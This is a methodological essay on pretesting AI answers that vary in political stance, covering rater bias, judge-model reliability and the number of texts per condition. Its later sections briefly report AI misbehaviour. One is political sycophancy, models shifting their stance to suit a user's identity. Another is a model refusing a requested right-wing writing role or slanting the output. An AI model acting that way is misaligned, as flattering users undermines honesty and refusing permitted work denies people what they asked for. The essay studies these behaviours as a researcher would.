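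The positions the hostile group gave the statements correlated 0.98 with the favourable group's and 0.935 with the Black judges'. Hinckley used the hostile group's results to pick 32 statements for a final scale, and the favourable group put them in the same order with one exception. He concluded that judges' own attitudes don't affect a carefully built scale.

These correlations are weaker evidence for a stance-intensity ladder than they look. A correlation measures how well two sets of positions fit a straight line, so it would still be 1 if one group placed the statements half as far apart as the other did. Hinckley's statements also ran from one extreme of the issue to the other, so two groups could agree on their positions more easily than on those of a ladder's answers, which all take the same side.

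The hostile group placed the average statement 0.27 of a pile closer to the favourable end than the favourable group did, a shift Hinckley thought too small to matter. But the differences had a standard deviation of 0.55 piles. If they were normally distributed, the two groups placed about one statement in ten more than a pile apart. Five levels that share the five piles on one side of neutral are only about one pile apart, so for some answers the disagreement could be as large as the gap between adjacent levels.

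### The judges Hinckley excluded

Like Thurstone and Chave, Hinckley took putting 30 or more statements in one pile as a sign of carelessness, and he excluded every judge who did so. An even spread would be about ten per pile. He noticed this bunching especially among the Black judges, but he did not report how many judges he removed.

Hovland and Sherif used the same 114 statements again in research published in 1952 and 1953, and reached the opposite conclusion. Sherif summarises the results in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*. About a third of the 300 students who sorted the statements were Black. Students with strong views crowded statements into the extreme piles, especially the one opposite their own view. The statements that moved were mostly neutral, while those with a clear position stayed in place. Students with moderate views spread the statements more evenly.

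Carelessness is a poor explanation for this pattern. Every student sorted the statements twice, about two weeks apart, once into eleven piles and once into as many piles as they liked. The students who crowded statements into the extremes when given eleven piles were the ones who used only three or four when they could choose. They could have been careless both times, but carelessness would not explain why they favoured the end opposite to their own opinion.

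So Hinckley's rule probably removed many of the judges in whom the effect was strongest, and his high correlations describe the judges who were left. Even among those, the hostile judges saw the statements as slightly more favourable on average, as Hovland and Sherif would have predicted. But Hinckley did not find a larger shift for neutral statements, which counts against their account.

Researchers pretesting AI answers face the same choice. A reader who rates all five answers on a ladder at 95 out of 100 may have clicked without reading, or may be a firm opponent who sees little difference between them. It is safer to catch careless readers with a check unrelated to their views on the issue, such as a factual question about the text, and to report the answers' positions with and without the readers who bunched their ratings together.

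### Assimilation and contrast

Social judgment theory explains these shifts by treating a person's own opinion as a reference point, an idea that comes from experiments on physical judgments. *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* proposes that lifting a reference weight shifts how people then judge a series of weights. Their judgments should shift towards the reference weight if it is at the end of the series or slightly beyond it (*assimilation*), and away from it if it is much further beyond the series (*contrast*).

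Applied to opinions, the theory predicts that people see a nearby position as closer to their own than it is, and a distant one as further away. A committed opponent of the four-day week might therefore read a mildly favourable answer as a strong one. An extreme answer can't be rated much stronger, so this reader would place the mild levels of the ladder closer to the top one.

LaFave and Sherif (1968), in *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure*, tested related predictions with 317 students, who sorted 25 short descriptions of people into as many piles as they wanted, from very integrationist to very segregationist. Only 7% of the Black students used five or more piles, compared with 23% of the members of a traditionalist southern fraternity and 36% of other white students. More than two thirds of the Black students used three or fewer. If someone divides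 the whole range of opinion into three piles, the answers in a ladder on one side of that range may fall into only one or two piles.

The evidence for displacement is weaker in this experiment. LaFave and Sherif found that judges disagreed more about where to put the moderate descriptions than the extreme ones. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the groups moved the moderate descriptions in opposite directions. The groups also differed in ways other than their involvement in the issue. LaFave and Sherif considered whether education could explain the results but thought this less likely because fraternity members also used fewer piles than the other white students.

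People who sort items into few piles may still be able to tell the items apart. Sherif describes an experiment by Carolyn Sherif in which people grouped cards numbered from 1 to 100. When the numbers had no further meaning, people grouped them by tens or in similar ways. When the same numbers were prices of clothes, the groups reflected what people of their income considered cheap or expensive. People disagree about where "expensive" begins, even though they all know that $60 is more than $50.

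Sherif makes the same point about pairwise comparisons, which he thinks show how well people discriminate rather than where they draw their boundaries. An opponent might pick the stronger of two answers every time and still rate both at 95. Pairwise comparisons could then put the answers in the same order for supporters and opponents, and only single ratings would show that the two groups place them at different strengths.

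### Balanced answers and the hostile media effect

Readers may also disagree about where neutral is. The *hostile media effect* is the tendency of people on both sides of a conflict to see the same news coverage as biased against them. In the classic experiment (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985), pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television reports on the 1982 massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the reports favoured the other side.

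If AI answers have the same effect, supporters of the four-day week will place a balanced answer slightly below 50 and opponents will place it slightly above. A researcher who measures each level's distance from a balanced anchor text would then have a different starting point for each group. In PARETO, both sides approved of balanced answers almost equally, but that doesn't rule out this difference, because people can approve of an answer they think leans a little against them.

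### How a difference in perception can look like tolerance

In this invented example, supporters and opponents of the four-day week rate the same five answers, all of which favour it. Both scales run from 0 to 100, as in the first section.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters: perceived extremity | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 |
| Supporters: approval | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
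| Opponents: perceived extremity | 79 | 87 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| Opponents: approval | 38 | 34 | 32 | 31 | 30 |

Supporters place the five levels at even intervals of strength, while opponents place them close together at the strong end. From level 1 to level 5, approval falls by 20 points among supporters but by only 8 among opponents. A researcher who plots approval against the level number would report that opponents dislike all the answers but are far more tolerant of extreme ones than supporters are, and might advise a developer that firm answers do little harm with opponents.

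Both groups' approval falls by exactly half a point for each additional point of perceived extremity. Opponents' approval falls less in total because they see less difference between the answers. Their approval might rise considerably if a developer wrote an answer they actually saw as mild.

A correlation would not show that the two groups place the answers differently. Their positions correlate at 0.95, which is higher than the 0.935 that Hinckley found between his hostile judges and his Black judges.

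One-sided ladders may be especially prone to this problem. According to LaFave and Sherif, Upshaw argued that Hovland and Sherif had found displacement only because some judges held opinions outside the range of the statements. LaFave and Sherif answered him by including items from both extremes. But on a ladder whose answers all favour the policy, opponents are always outside the range, so displacement would be expected even on Upshaw's account. Adding a few answers against the policy to the pretest would bring opponents' opinions inside the range, though it would also mean some extra reading.

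### What newer datasets show

Two collections of news texts can be used to check whether ordinary annotators with opposing views label the same text alike, though neither involves AI answers. Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, had about 400 Americans label 2,050 opinions from news articles. Eight people judged whether each opinion agreed with the claim that global warming is a serious concern, disagreed with it or was neutral.

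Their statistical model gives each annotator a bias term. The label depends on the sum

*q*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ,

where *q*ᵢ is the stance of sentence *i* and *w*ⱼ is the bias of annotator *j*. A high sum makes "agree" the most likely label, and a low one makes "disagree" the most likely. The average bias can differ between groups, such as Republicans and others.

Luo and colleagues expected a contrast effect, in which people who doubt global warming would see more sentences as alarmist. They found a slight one. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to choose "agree", so if 40% of the others chose it for a sentence, about 42% of Republicans would.

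This is reassuring about the direction of a stance but less informative about its intensity. With only three labels, a mild and an extreme sentence on the same side both count as "agree", so the labels can't show whether readers bunch such sentences together. Party membership is also a rough measure of commitment, and the older experiments found displacement mainly among people with strong views.

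In *DpgMedia2019* (Yeh, Loni and colleagues, 2019), subscribers to Dutch newspapers rated how partisan articles were on a graded scale from "unbiased" to "extremely biased". Those who placed themselves on the extreme right chose the three most partisan ratings less often than other groups, but they made up only 0.14% of the self-descriptions. That would be about five people if the percentage refers to the roughly 3,900 annotators. Yeh and colleagues saw no significant difference between the groups and kept the raw ratings. Subscribers chose which articles to rate, so the groups may not have rated the same ones.

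Agreement was low in general. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.18 even after Yeh and colleagues had removed unreliable annotators. It was 0.54 to 0.64 for the global-warming labels. Readers on the same side may therefore disagree widely about how strong a text's stance is, so a researcher needs enough readers in each group before attributing a difference to politics.

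### Four remedies and their costs

Every remedy requires the researcher to know the panel's opinions. Asking after the ratings is risky because the AI answers may have changed those opinions, and asking just before may remind readers which side they are on. A separate survey a few days earlier, with questions on several issues, avoids both problems, but some readers will drop out before the ratings. The survey should also ask how much the issue matters to them. If opponents care strongly and supporters care little, the two groups may rate the answers differently because of how much they care rather than which side they are on.

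The next table shows what two of the remedies would do to the invented ladder.

| Perceived extremity | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 |
| Opponents | 79 | 87 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| Average of a balanced panel | 67 | 76 | 83 | 89 | 95 |
| Opponents, with a correction for rater bias | 65 | 73 | 77 | 79 | 81 |

**A balanced panel** has equal numbers of supporters and opponents, which stops the larger group from deciding the positions. But here the average describes neither group. The averaged steps of 9, 7, 6 and 6 points look nearly even, so the researcher might think that the ladder has passed. When plotted against these averages, supporters' approval still seems to fall by 0.71 points per point of extremity, and opponents' by only 0.29. The main practical difficulty is recruitment, since one side may be harder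 to find, as conservatives were for PARETO.

Using a separate scale for each group solves this. When the researcher plots each group's approval against that group's own positions, both slopes are 0.5. This requires a panel twice as large. The 20-question ladder from the previous section would need 32,000 comparisons instead of 16,000. It would also need single ratings from both groups, because comparisons alone may miss the bunching.

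The researcher can also compare the groups only where their scales overlap, from 79 to 95 in the example. To learn how opponents react to an answer they place at 60, the researcher would have to write milder answers for them. A full ladder for each group would give both groups even steps, but they would then be reading different texts, and a difference in approval could come from the wording.

A deeper problem with separate scales is that opponents may call every answer extreme because they dislike it. The plot would then partly use their dislike to explain their dislike. Using different people for the pretest and the main study doesn't remove this problem, since both samples of opponents would share the dislike. The researcher can at least show the results both by level and by each group's own positions, and say so if the conclusion changes.

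**A model with rater effects** needs several ratings from each reader and someone who can fit and check it. A single bias term, like the one in Luo and colleagues' first model, corrects for readers who rate everything higher. In the example, the opponents' ratings are 14 points higher on average, and subtracting 14 from them gives the last row of the table. The steps are still as uneven as before, and the groups now differ by 14 points on level 5, where they had agreed.

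Luo and colleagues also used a second model, which weights the text by *v* and the annotator's habits by 1 − *v*, where *v* measures how much attention the annotator gives the text. This model can represent a reader who responds weakly to all differences, but not one who separates levels 1 and 2 and merges levels 4 and 5. Representing the second reader requires a separate term for each group at each level, which amounts to giving each group its own scale. The model can still combine data from many questions, so each position needs fewer ratings if opponents bunch the answers in a similar way on every issue.

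**Keeping only answers that both groups place alike** simplifies the main study, because the researcher can use one set of positions for everyone. But it can eliminate much of the ladder. In the example, only levels 4 and 5 remain if the researcher allows a difference of at most 10 points. Hovland and Sherif's results suggest that the mild levels will usually be the ones dropped, and without them the researcher can't detect a peak at a moderate stance. The researcher would have to write many more candidates to replace them, and might still find none that both sides see as mild.

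Showing that the two groups agree also takes a large panel. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups' averages is about 5.5 points with 100 readers in each group and 3.5 points with 250.

For most studies, the best compromise is to use one set of answers, pretest it on a balanced panel and report the positions for each group separately. Filtering makes more sense for anchor texts, because a study needs only two or three of them and they have to mean the same to everyone.

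## Can a language-model judge replace the human panel?

A judge model can score hundreds of candidate answers in less time than it takes to recruit a panel, and it often ranks political texts much as people do. It is less reliable at judging how far apart the texts are, and a single score can't show that supporters and opponents place an answer differently. Researchers can therefore use a judge to narrow a large set of candidates, but people should rate the positions of the final answers.

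The evidence comes from speeches, advertisements, televised debates and AI answers that span a whole range of opinion. A language-model judge would probably do worse than this evidence suggests on five answers that all take the same side, because those answers are harder to tell apart.

### Three ways to get a score

The simplest method is to show the model one answer, describe the scale and ask for a number, for instance from 1 (barely favours the policy) to 9 (allows no doubt).

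A refinement uses the probabilities behind that number. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, such as a short word or a digit, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before one is chosen. If *P*(7) is the probability that the next token is "7", and so on, the probability-weighted score is

[1 × *P*(1) + 2 × *P*(2) + ... + 9 × *P*(9)] / [*P*(1) + *P*(2) + ... + *P*(9)].

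The division corrects for any probability that the model gives to tokens outside the scale. Here are two invented answers:

| | *P*(7) | *P*(8) | *P*(9) | Direct score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 8 | 7.9 |
| Answer B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 8 | 8.3 |

The direct scores are equal because 8 is the most probable number for both answers. The weighted scores show a difference.

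The remaining method is to have the language model compare answers in pairs, then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results, as with human readers. Each pair should go to the language model in both orders, because a text's position in the prompt can affect the choice. A judge that picks the same answer every time also causes the infinite gaps described in the section on human panels. Recording the probability of each choice instead of only the choice itself helps, although that probability isn't the share of people who would make the choice.

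Comparing all pairs of 30 candidates in both orders takes 870 requests, while direct scores take 30.

Calculating weighted scores requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial models restrict. When Licht and colleagues tried the method with GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, which typically left out at least one number on the scale for more than 90% of texts. They also avoided asking models to reason step by step, because earlier research had found that this can distort the probabilities. The method therefore works best with an open-weight model that answers without reasoning first.

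### How closely the methods match people

In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht and colleagues tested these methods on three collections of texts that people had already compared in pairs:

| Texts | Number | Human-judged pairs | What people compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey replies about immigration | 334 | 6,489 | Fear or worry about immigration |
| US Senate advertisements | 935 | 9,489 | Negativity towards candidates |
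| Statements in congressional hearings | 3,499 | 38,348 | Grandstanding, as opposed to seeking facts |

The study used five open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are now old. The direct scores clustered on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. On finer scales, such as 0–100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. The models' scores agreed only moderately at best, even within a family, so the choice of judge could change which answers get similar scores.

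The next table shows how the other methods performed on 100 texts from each collection. The first figure in each cell is the rank correlation with the human scores, which is higher when the judge's ordering of the texts is closer to the human one. The second is the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between the judge's score and the human one on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

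| Method | Immigration replies | Advertisements | Hearing statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, pairwise comparisons | 0.84 / 0.16 | 0.87 / 0.19 | 0.56 / 0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, weighted scores | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.66 / 0.29 |
| Small model trained on 1,000 pairs | 0.83 / 0.23 | 0.88 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.21 |
| Small model trained on 2,000 pairs | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.22 |

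(The prompts for Qwen included five examples.)

Licht and colleagues conclude that comparisons beat plain direct scores and that weighted scores do at least as well as comparisons, at a lower cost. This is a fair summary of how well the methods rank items. For the distances between items, however, Qwen 2.5 72B's comparisons came closer to the human scores than its weighted scores did on two of the three collections. When given five examples, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B also did better with comparisons on two collections, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so on all three. Part of this advantage may be artificial, because the human scores, like the comparison scores, came from a Bradley-Terry model. Even so, this study isn't a good reason to rule out comparisons for measuring the spacing of a ladder.

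The bottom two rows describe fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. The model was DeBERTa-v3-large, which is far smaller than Qwen 2.5 72B. It was trained on pairs in which people had marked the more extreme text, using the same objective as a reward model, and could then score single texts. According to the article's abstract, 1,000 pairs can be enough to match or exceed prompting. On rank correlation, 1,000 pairs were enough for this model only on the hearing statements, while 2,000 were also enough on the immigration replies.

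A human pretest for a ladder can easily produce 1,000 comparisons, so fine-tuning is practical. However, the test texts came from the same collections as the training texts. A model trained on answers about the four-day week may not detect a strong stance on gun control.

### Why bunching harms spacing more than order

Suppose that readers place five answers at even distances, and a judge gives them these invented scores from 1 to 9:

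| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' average (0–100) | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 |
| Judge's score (1–9) | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The judge never puts a weaker answer above a stronger one, and the rank correlation is 0.89. But it scores four equal steps as 2, 0, 0 and 1. A researcher who trusted these scores would throw out two good levels as duplicates and write unneeded replacements.

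This happened with real texts too. On the advertisements, without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B had almost the same rank correlation with people's ratings (0.89 and 0.91), but Llama's error was 0.29 and Qwen's was 0.13. Llama's scores were weighted by probability, but weighting can't help much when a model puts nearly all the probability on one number. If one answer gets an 8 with 99% probability and another with 98%, with the rest on 9, the weighted scores are 8.01 and 8.02, which keeps the answers in order but leaves almost no distance between them.

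A researcher can partly correct uneven distances with a conversion table that replaces each judge score with the average position readers gave to answers with that score. The table can widen a step that the judge compressed, but it can't separate answers that the judge gave the same score.

### Agreement on political position

*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* comes closer to measuring stance. In it, 22 models placed 23,228 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), or marked them as not political. Each model scored every argument five times. Two groups of people then checked the results.

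The members of one group read single arguments and said whether they were political. Three people judged each of 1,000 arguments, and their agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31. On the 800 arguments for which the models' predictions were clearest, the models agreed with one another at 0.58, but the median agreement between a model and the human majority was only 0.42. (The abstract gives the 0.58 as agreement between people and models. According to the results section, it is agreement between models.)

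People in the other group compared 934 pairs drawn from 100 political arguments. In half of the judgements they chose the more left-wing argument, and in the other half the more right-wing one. The two wordings gave similar rankings, with an alpha of 0.89. Rankings from individual models' scores agreed with the human ranking at 0.52 to 0.80, and averaging the predictions of all 22 models raised this to 0.81. The abstract's figure of 0.86 is for the best model, and only on pairs where both the people and a group of models were confident.

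The study supports the view that a judge model's direct scores can recover much of the order in people's comparisons, especially where people agree. But people may not agree about the levels of a ladder. Even with arguments from both left and right, all three people who saw a pair under one wording gave the same reply only about a quarter of the time. The study doesn't test whether judge models do better when they compare texts than when they score them singly. People answered different questions in the two human tasks, and the researchers derived the models' comparisons from their direct scores.

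A test on actual AI answers gave a weaker result. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied how far 13 models shift their political stance to suit the user. Three judge models, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, scored each answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and their scores were averaged. To check the judges, three people rated 100 answers from −3 to +3. The judges' average correlated at 0.626 with the people's average, so it accounted for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings.

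Several features of this check make the figure hard to generalise:

- The raters were unpaid volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory in Taiwan, and they were judging positions in US politics.
- The sample was deliberately hard. All 100 answers were replies to users who had revealed both a political identity and an opinion, the condition in which the judges agreed least with one another.
- With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.73.
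- An average of three people is itself imprecise, which lowers the correlation even if the judges are right.

The first point could raise or lower the figure, while the second and fourth suggest that judges may do better on easier answers with a larger panel. But the correlation would be just as high if the judges had placed every answer three points too far to the right. Fu and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they study shifts between conditions, where a constant error cancels out. A researcher who wants to know how far level 1 of a ladder is from neutral needs the actual positions.

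### Judging against left and right anchors

A score such as 7 has no fixed meaning for a judge model. One remedy is to show the judge two reference answers and ask where a new answer falls between them. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a model to write more balanced answers. For each of about 500 topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. A judge then scored the trained model's answers from 1 (towards the left-wing answer) to 5 (towards the right-wing answer), and a score of 3 earned the highest reward for balance.

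The anchors set the scale separately for each topic, which a general description of "slightly left" can't do. But the midpoint is neutral only if the two anchors are equally far from neutral. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100 with 50 as neutral, the left anchor is at 20 and the right anchor is at 60, because the model softened the right-wing text. The midpoint is then 40. A neutral answer at 50 is three quarters of the way to the right anchor, so it gets a 4 and looks right-leaning. Phan and colleagues warn that a model trained on such scores would inherit the slant.

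They therefore audited four models as possible writers of anchors. For three models, at least 97.6% of the pairs differed enough to be usable, compared with only 44.6% for GPT-5.5. In 1.9% of its pairs, GPT-5.5 refused the right-wing role or wrote a left-leaning answer instead, mostly on topics related to identity and race. But a judge model carried out this audit, so a slant common to all the models could have gone unnoticed.

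For a ladder, the better anchors are answers that a human panel has already placed, such as a balanced answer and a level-5 answer. The judge then only has to interpolate between known positions. This approach still needs to be tested. When Licht and colleagues chose examples to illustrate particular points on their 1–9 scale, the scores were not consistently better than with five random examples, though the chosen examples were not a matched pair for each topic.

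### The judge's own politics

A judge with political leanings might place a mild answer from the opposing side too far out, as committed human readers sometimes do. Models certainly differ in their leanings. When Phan and colleagues made models choose between US policy proposals, GPT-5.5 came out at −8.0 on an axis that puts Joe Biden at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Claude Opus 4.7 was at −5.0 and Grok 4.3 at +3.0. (The politicians' positions are themselves a language model's simulations.)

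These figures measure which policies a model picks and don't measure how it judges texts. A left-leaning model could still place right-wing answers accurately, just as a left-leaning political scientist can. In the same study, the researchers had four judge models score how evenly other models treated left-wing and right-wing topics. All four ranked the newly trained model first, but its score ranged from 45% with DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge to 62% with GPT-5.5. None of the four judges is known to lean right, so their agreement can't rule out a shared lean.

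Researchers can use a certainty ladder to check whether the judge treats both sides of an issue alike. They write mirrored answers, one saying that a four-day week "would clearly be the better standard" and one saying that it "would clearly be the worse standard", and have the judge place both. The judge fails the check if it puts the second much further from neutral than the first and a balanced human panel doesn't.

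### When one model family writes and grades

Circularity is a more serious problem for a ladder. If a model writes "beyond any doubt" when asked for an extreme answer, a judge from the same family will probably also associate the phrase with extremity. The judge's score would then match the requested intensity but be weak evidence of how readers would rate the answer. This can happen without any favouritism, because both models learned similar associations.

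Published studies often have some overlap of this kind. Two of Fu and colleagues' judges were also among the 13 models they tested. Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro both to write the anchors and as the judge during training, so they used GPT-5.5 for the final evaluation.

The judges seem to have shown little outright favouritism towards their own models there. All four also scored their own model's answers, and for balance of rhetoric those scores were between 0 and about 2 percentage points higher than the judge's general strictness and the model's average would predict. With four judges and six commercial models, that difference could be chance.

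Choosing a judge from another company reduces the overlap, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu, 2025) had three models compare 123 US federal agencies by how liberal people perceive them to be. Their scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with a 2014 survey of federal executives. Two of the models, Mistral Small 3 and Phi-4, correlated with the survey at 0.80 and 0.82. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.92, compared with the roughly 0.66 (0.80 × 0.82) expected if they had departed from the survey for unrelated reasons.

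Some of what the two models have in common may be correct, since the survey was old and had errors of its own. Judging well-known agencies by name is also a different task from judging texts. Still, given these numbers, adding more judge models is a poor substitute for adding people, because models with the same error will agree with each other and still be wrong.

### Sensitivity to wording

Changing the prompt can change the scores even when the answers stay the same. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the rank correlation of Qwen 2.5 7B on the immigration replies from 0.63 to 0.81. With Llama 3.1 8B on the hearing statements, adding examples raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.57 to 0.61, but increased the error from 0.16 to 0.39. A researcher who checked only the rank correlation would have kept the examples, even though they made the spacing of the scores much less accurate.

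Judge models shift their verdicts towards confident-sounding answers, as an earlier section described, so a stray "clearly" could raise an answer's score in a ladder meant to vary only the policy position. It could also raise human ratings, but perhaps by a different amount, because a model processes every word and a participant may skim past the only one that changed.

To test how stable the scores are, the researcher can ask the judge the same question in three or four wordings, including a reversed one ("Which answer is less strongly in favour?"), and compare the results. If the ranking of two candidates changes with the wording, the judge's scores can't distinguish them.

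### One score for every reader

Even a judge that matched the average reader perfectly wouldn't show how far apart supporters and opponents place an answer. The probabilities behind a weighted score don't show this either, because they describe the model's uncertainty about which number comes next. A model can put 99% on a single number even if readers are deeply divided.

The researcher could tell the judge to answer as an opponent of the policy would. This might produce a plausible second set of scores, but they would rely on the model's stereotype of opponents. Fu and colleagues found that all 13 models shifted their own answers when given only a description of the user's political type, some far more than others. The size of a simulated disagreement could therefore depend mostly on the choice of model. To check it, the researcher would need ratings from real opponents, which would make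 the simulation unnecessary.

### Is the judge as good as one more reader?

Defenders of judge models can reply that human ratings are also noisy, biased and sensitive to wording, so the models should be compared with real people, not a perfect standard. Licht and colleagues provide some support for this view. For the advertisements, Qwen 2.5 72B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the crowd's comparisons, against 0.85 for experts' direct ratings. The researchers also had four people rejudge pairs of immigration replies that the models and the crowd had ranked in clearly opposite ways. They sided with the model in the vast majority of cases, although two of the four had co-written the study.

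Calderon and colleagues (2025) have proposed a statistical test for deciding when a model can replace human annotators. The general idea of such a test is to leave out one reader at a time and see whether the judge or the missing reader is closer to the others. Suppose three readers place an answer at 60, 70 and 80, and the judge places it at 72:

| Reader left out | Average of the other two | Reader's distance from it | Judge's distance from it | Closer |
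|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 15 | 3 | Judge |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 2 | Reader |
| 80 | 65 | 15 | 7 | Judge |

The researcher repeats this for many answers and tests whether the judge comes closer often enough to rule out luck. This test is fairer than an arbitrary cut-off such as "a correlation above 0.8", because the standard adjusts to how much people disagree.

Passing such a test is a good argument for using the model in labelling tasks, where two or three people usually read each text. A ladder requires more, because its positions are averages over a hundred readers or more. Averaging largely cancels the errors of individual readers, but the judge repeats the same error each time. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a typical reader is about 16 points from the average. A judge that places every level-5 answer 10 points too low would usually be closer to the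 average than such a reader, so it would pass. But if the levels are 10 points apart, it would also merge level 5 with level 4.

### How much human data the check needs

The quality of a check depends on how many answers it includes and how many readers rate each one. Too few readers make even a perfect judge look bad. Suppose that the five levels of a ladder lie at 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95, and that individual ratings again have a standard deviation of 20 points. A judge that knew the true positions would have about the following correlation with the readers' average:

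| Readers per answer | Correlation for a perfect judge |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.98 |

With three readers per answer, a correlation of 0.7 could come from an excellent judge or a mediocre one. Twenty readers per answer are enough to distinguish the two.

The number of answers determines how precisely the correlation is estimated. If the observed correlation is 0.86, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.72 to 0.93 with 30 answers and 0.80 to 0.90 with 100. A reasonable check for a study of 20 questions would therefore use 100 answers, one per level for each question. With 20 readers for each answer, that requires 2,000 ratings, or 20 each from 100 people. Checking the judge separately against supporters and opponents requires 20 readers from each side for each answer, which doubles the total to 4,000 ratings.

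The same data can show whether the judge spaces the levels as readers do. Each level has 400 ratings, so the average step between two neighbouring levels has a margin of error of around 3 points, or somewhat more because each person contributes several ratings. If readers see a step of 10 points between levels 4 and 5 and the converted judge scores show a step of 2, the judge is understating the difference at the top of the scale. A researcher who looked only at the overall correlation could miss this.

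The check applies to one judge model, one prompt and one kind of answer. A new model version needs a new check, and so does a switch from rating certainty to rating policy position.

### Who should do what

Judges are most useful when there are too many candidates for people to read. Suppose a model has written six candidates for each of five levels on 20 questions, or 600 answers in total. Each question has 30 candidates, which form 29 neighbouring pairs when ranked. At 200 comparisons per pair, people would need to make 29 × 200 × 20 = 116,000 comparisons to place them all. If a judge first cuts the list to seven per question, people need to make 6 × 200 × 20 = 24,000.

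In this first round, the judge should find clear failures, such as answers that take the wrong side, "extreme" answers that score like moderate ones because the writing model softened them, and near-duplicates. The judge should come from a different model family than the writing model and compare answers only within a question. The researcher should not reject answers over small differences in score. The example keeps seven answers for five levels because the researcher should keep both candidates when the judge can't reliably separate them.

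The panel should also rate a random tenth of the rejected answers, 46 in this example. If the panel sees only the answers the judge accepted, the researcher can't tell whether the judge is rejecting good ones. If the panel places many of the rejected answers at the level the writer intended, the screening rule is too strict.

The panel then places the finalists as described in the section on human panels, with supporters and opponents reported separately. The main study's analysis uses these positions, not the judge's scores. If an answer later needs a small correction, the judge can help choose the new wording before the retest.

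## How many different answers does each level need?

Two answers that raters see as equally extreme can still get different approval ratings, because one has a better example or a clumsier opening. If each level has only one answer, the researcher can't separate these differences from the effect of stance. For example, the level-3 answer on the four-day week might mention parents who could collect their children from school, while the level-5 answer mentions software teams. If level 3 gets higher ratings, raters may prefer a moderate stance, or they may just like reading about parents. Recruiting more raters doesn't help, since they would all read the same two answers.

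In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, Clark (1973) criticised researchers who tested a small set of words and then drew conclusions about language in general. Wolsiefer, writing about tests of implicit attitudes, explains that, as a consequence, the results apply to new participants only if they see exactly the same materials.

*Generalizing about Messages* (Jackson and Jacobs, 1983) made the same case for experiments on messages. According to *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"* (Brashers and Jackson, 1999), Jackson and Jacobs wanted researchers to use several messages for each treatment and to treat the differences between those messages as random variation. Wells and Windschitl (1999) recommend using several examples of a category, known as *stimulus sampling*, whenever the examples might differ from one another. Yet nearly all the survey experiments that Fong and Grimmer reviewed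 used a single text per condition.

Repeating a study with the same texts also repeats their quirks. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* gives the example of the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to take more risks than individuals. Almost all of that research used one set of materials, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

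### How much error a single text adds

Suppose each level has *k* independently written answers, and each answer gets *n* ratings, all from different raters. The variance of the difference between two levels' average ratings is then

2 × [text variance / *k* + rating variance / (*kn*)].

The *text variance* measures how much answers at the same level would differ in average rating if a very large number of people rated each one. The *rating variance* measures how much people differ in their ratings of the same answer. The sum is doubled because both levels have these errors.

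Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 7 the standard deviation is 0.5 between texts and 1.5 between ratings of one text, and that each level gets 500 ratings. With one text per level, the variance of the difference between two level means is 2 × (0.25 + 2.25/500) = 0.509, so the standard error is about 0.71. If the same 500 ratings are spread evenly over ten texts per level, the variance is 2 × (0.25/10 + 2.25/500) = 0.059, and the standard error is about 0.24.

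| Texts per level | Ratings per text | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 250 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.14 |

A standard error of 0.71 means a 95% margin of about 1.4 points, which would hide most plausible effects of stance. Collecting 5,000 ratings per level instead of 500 would leave the standard error at 0.71, because nearly all the error comes from the text.

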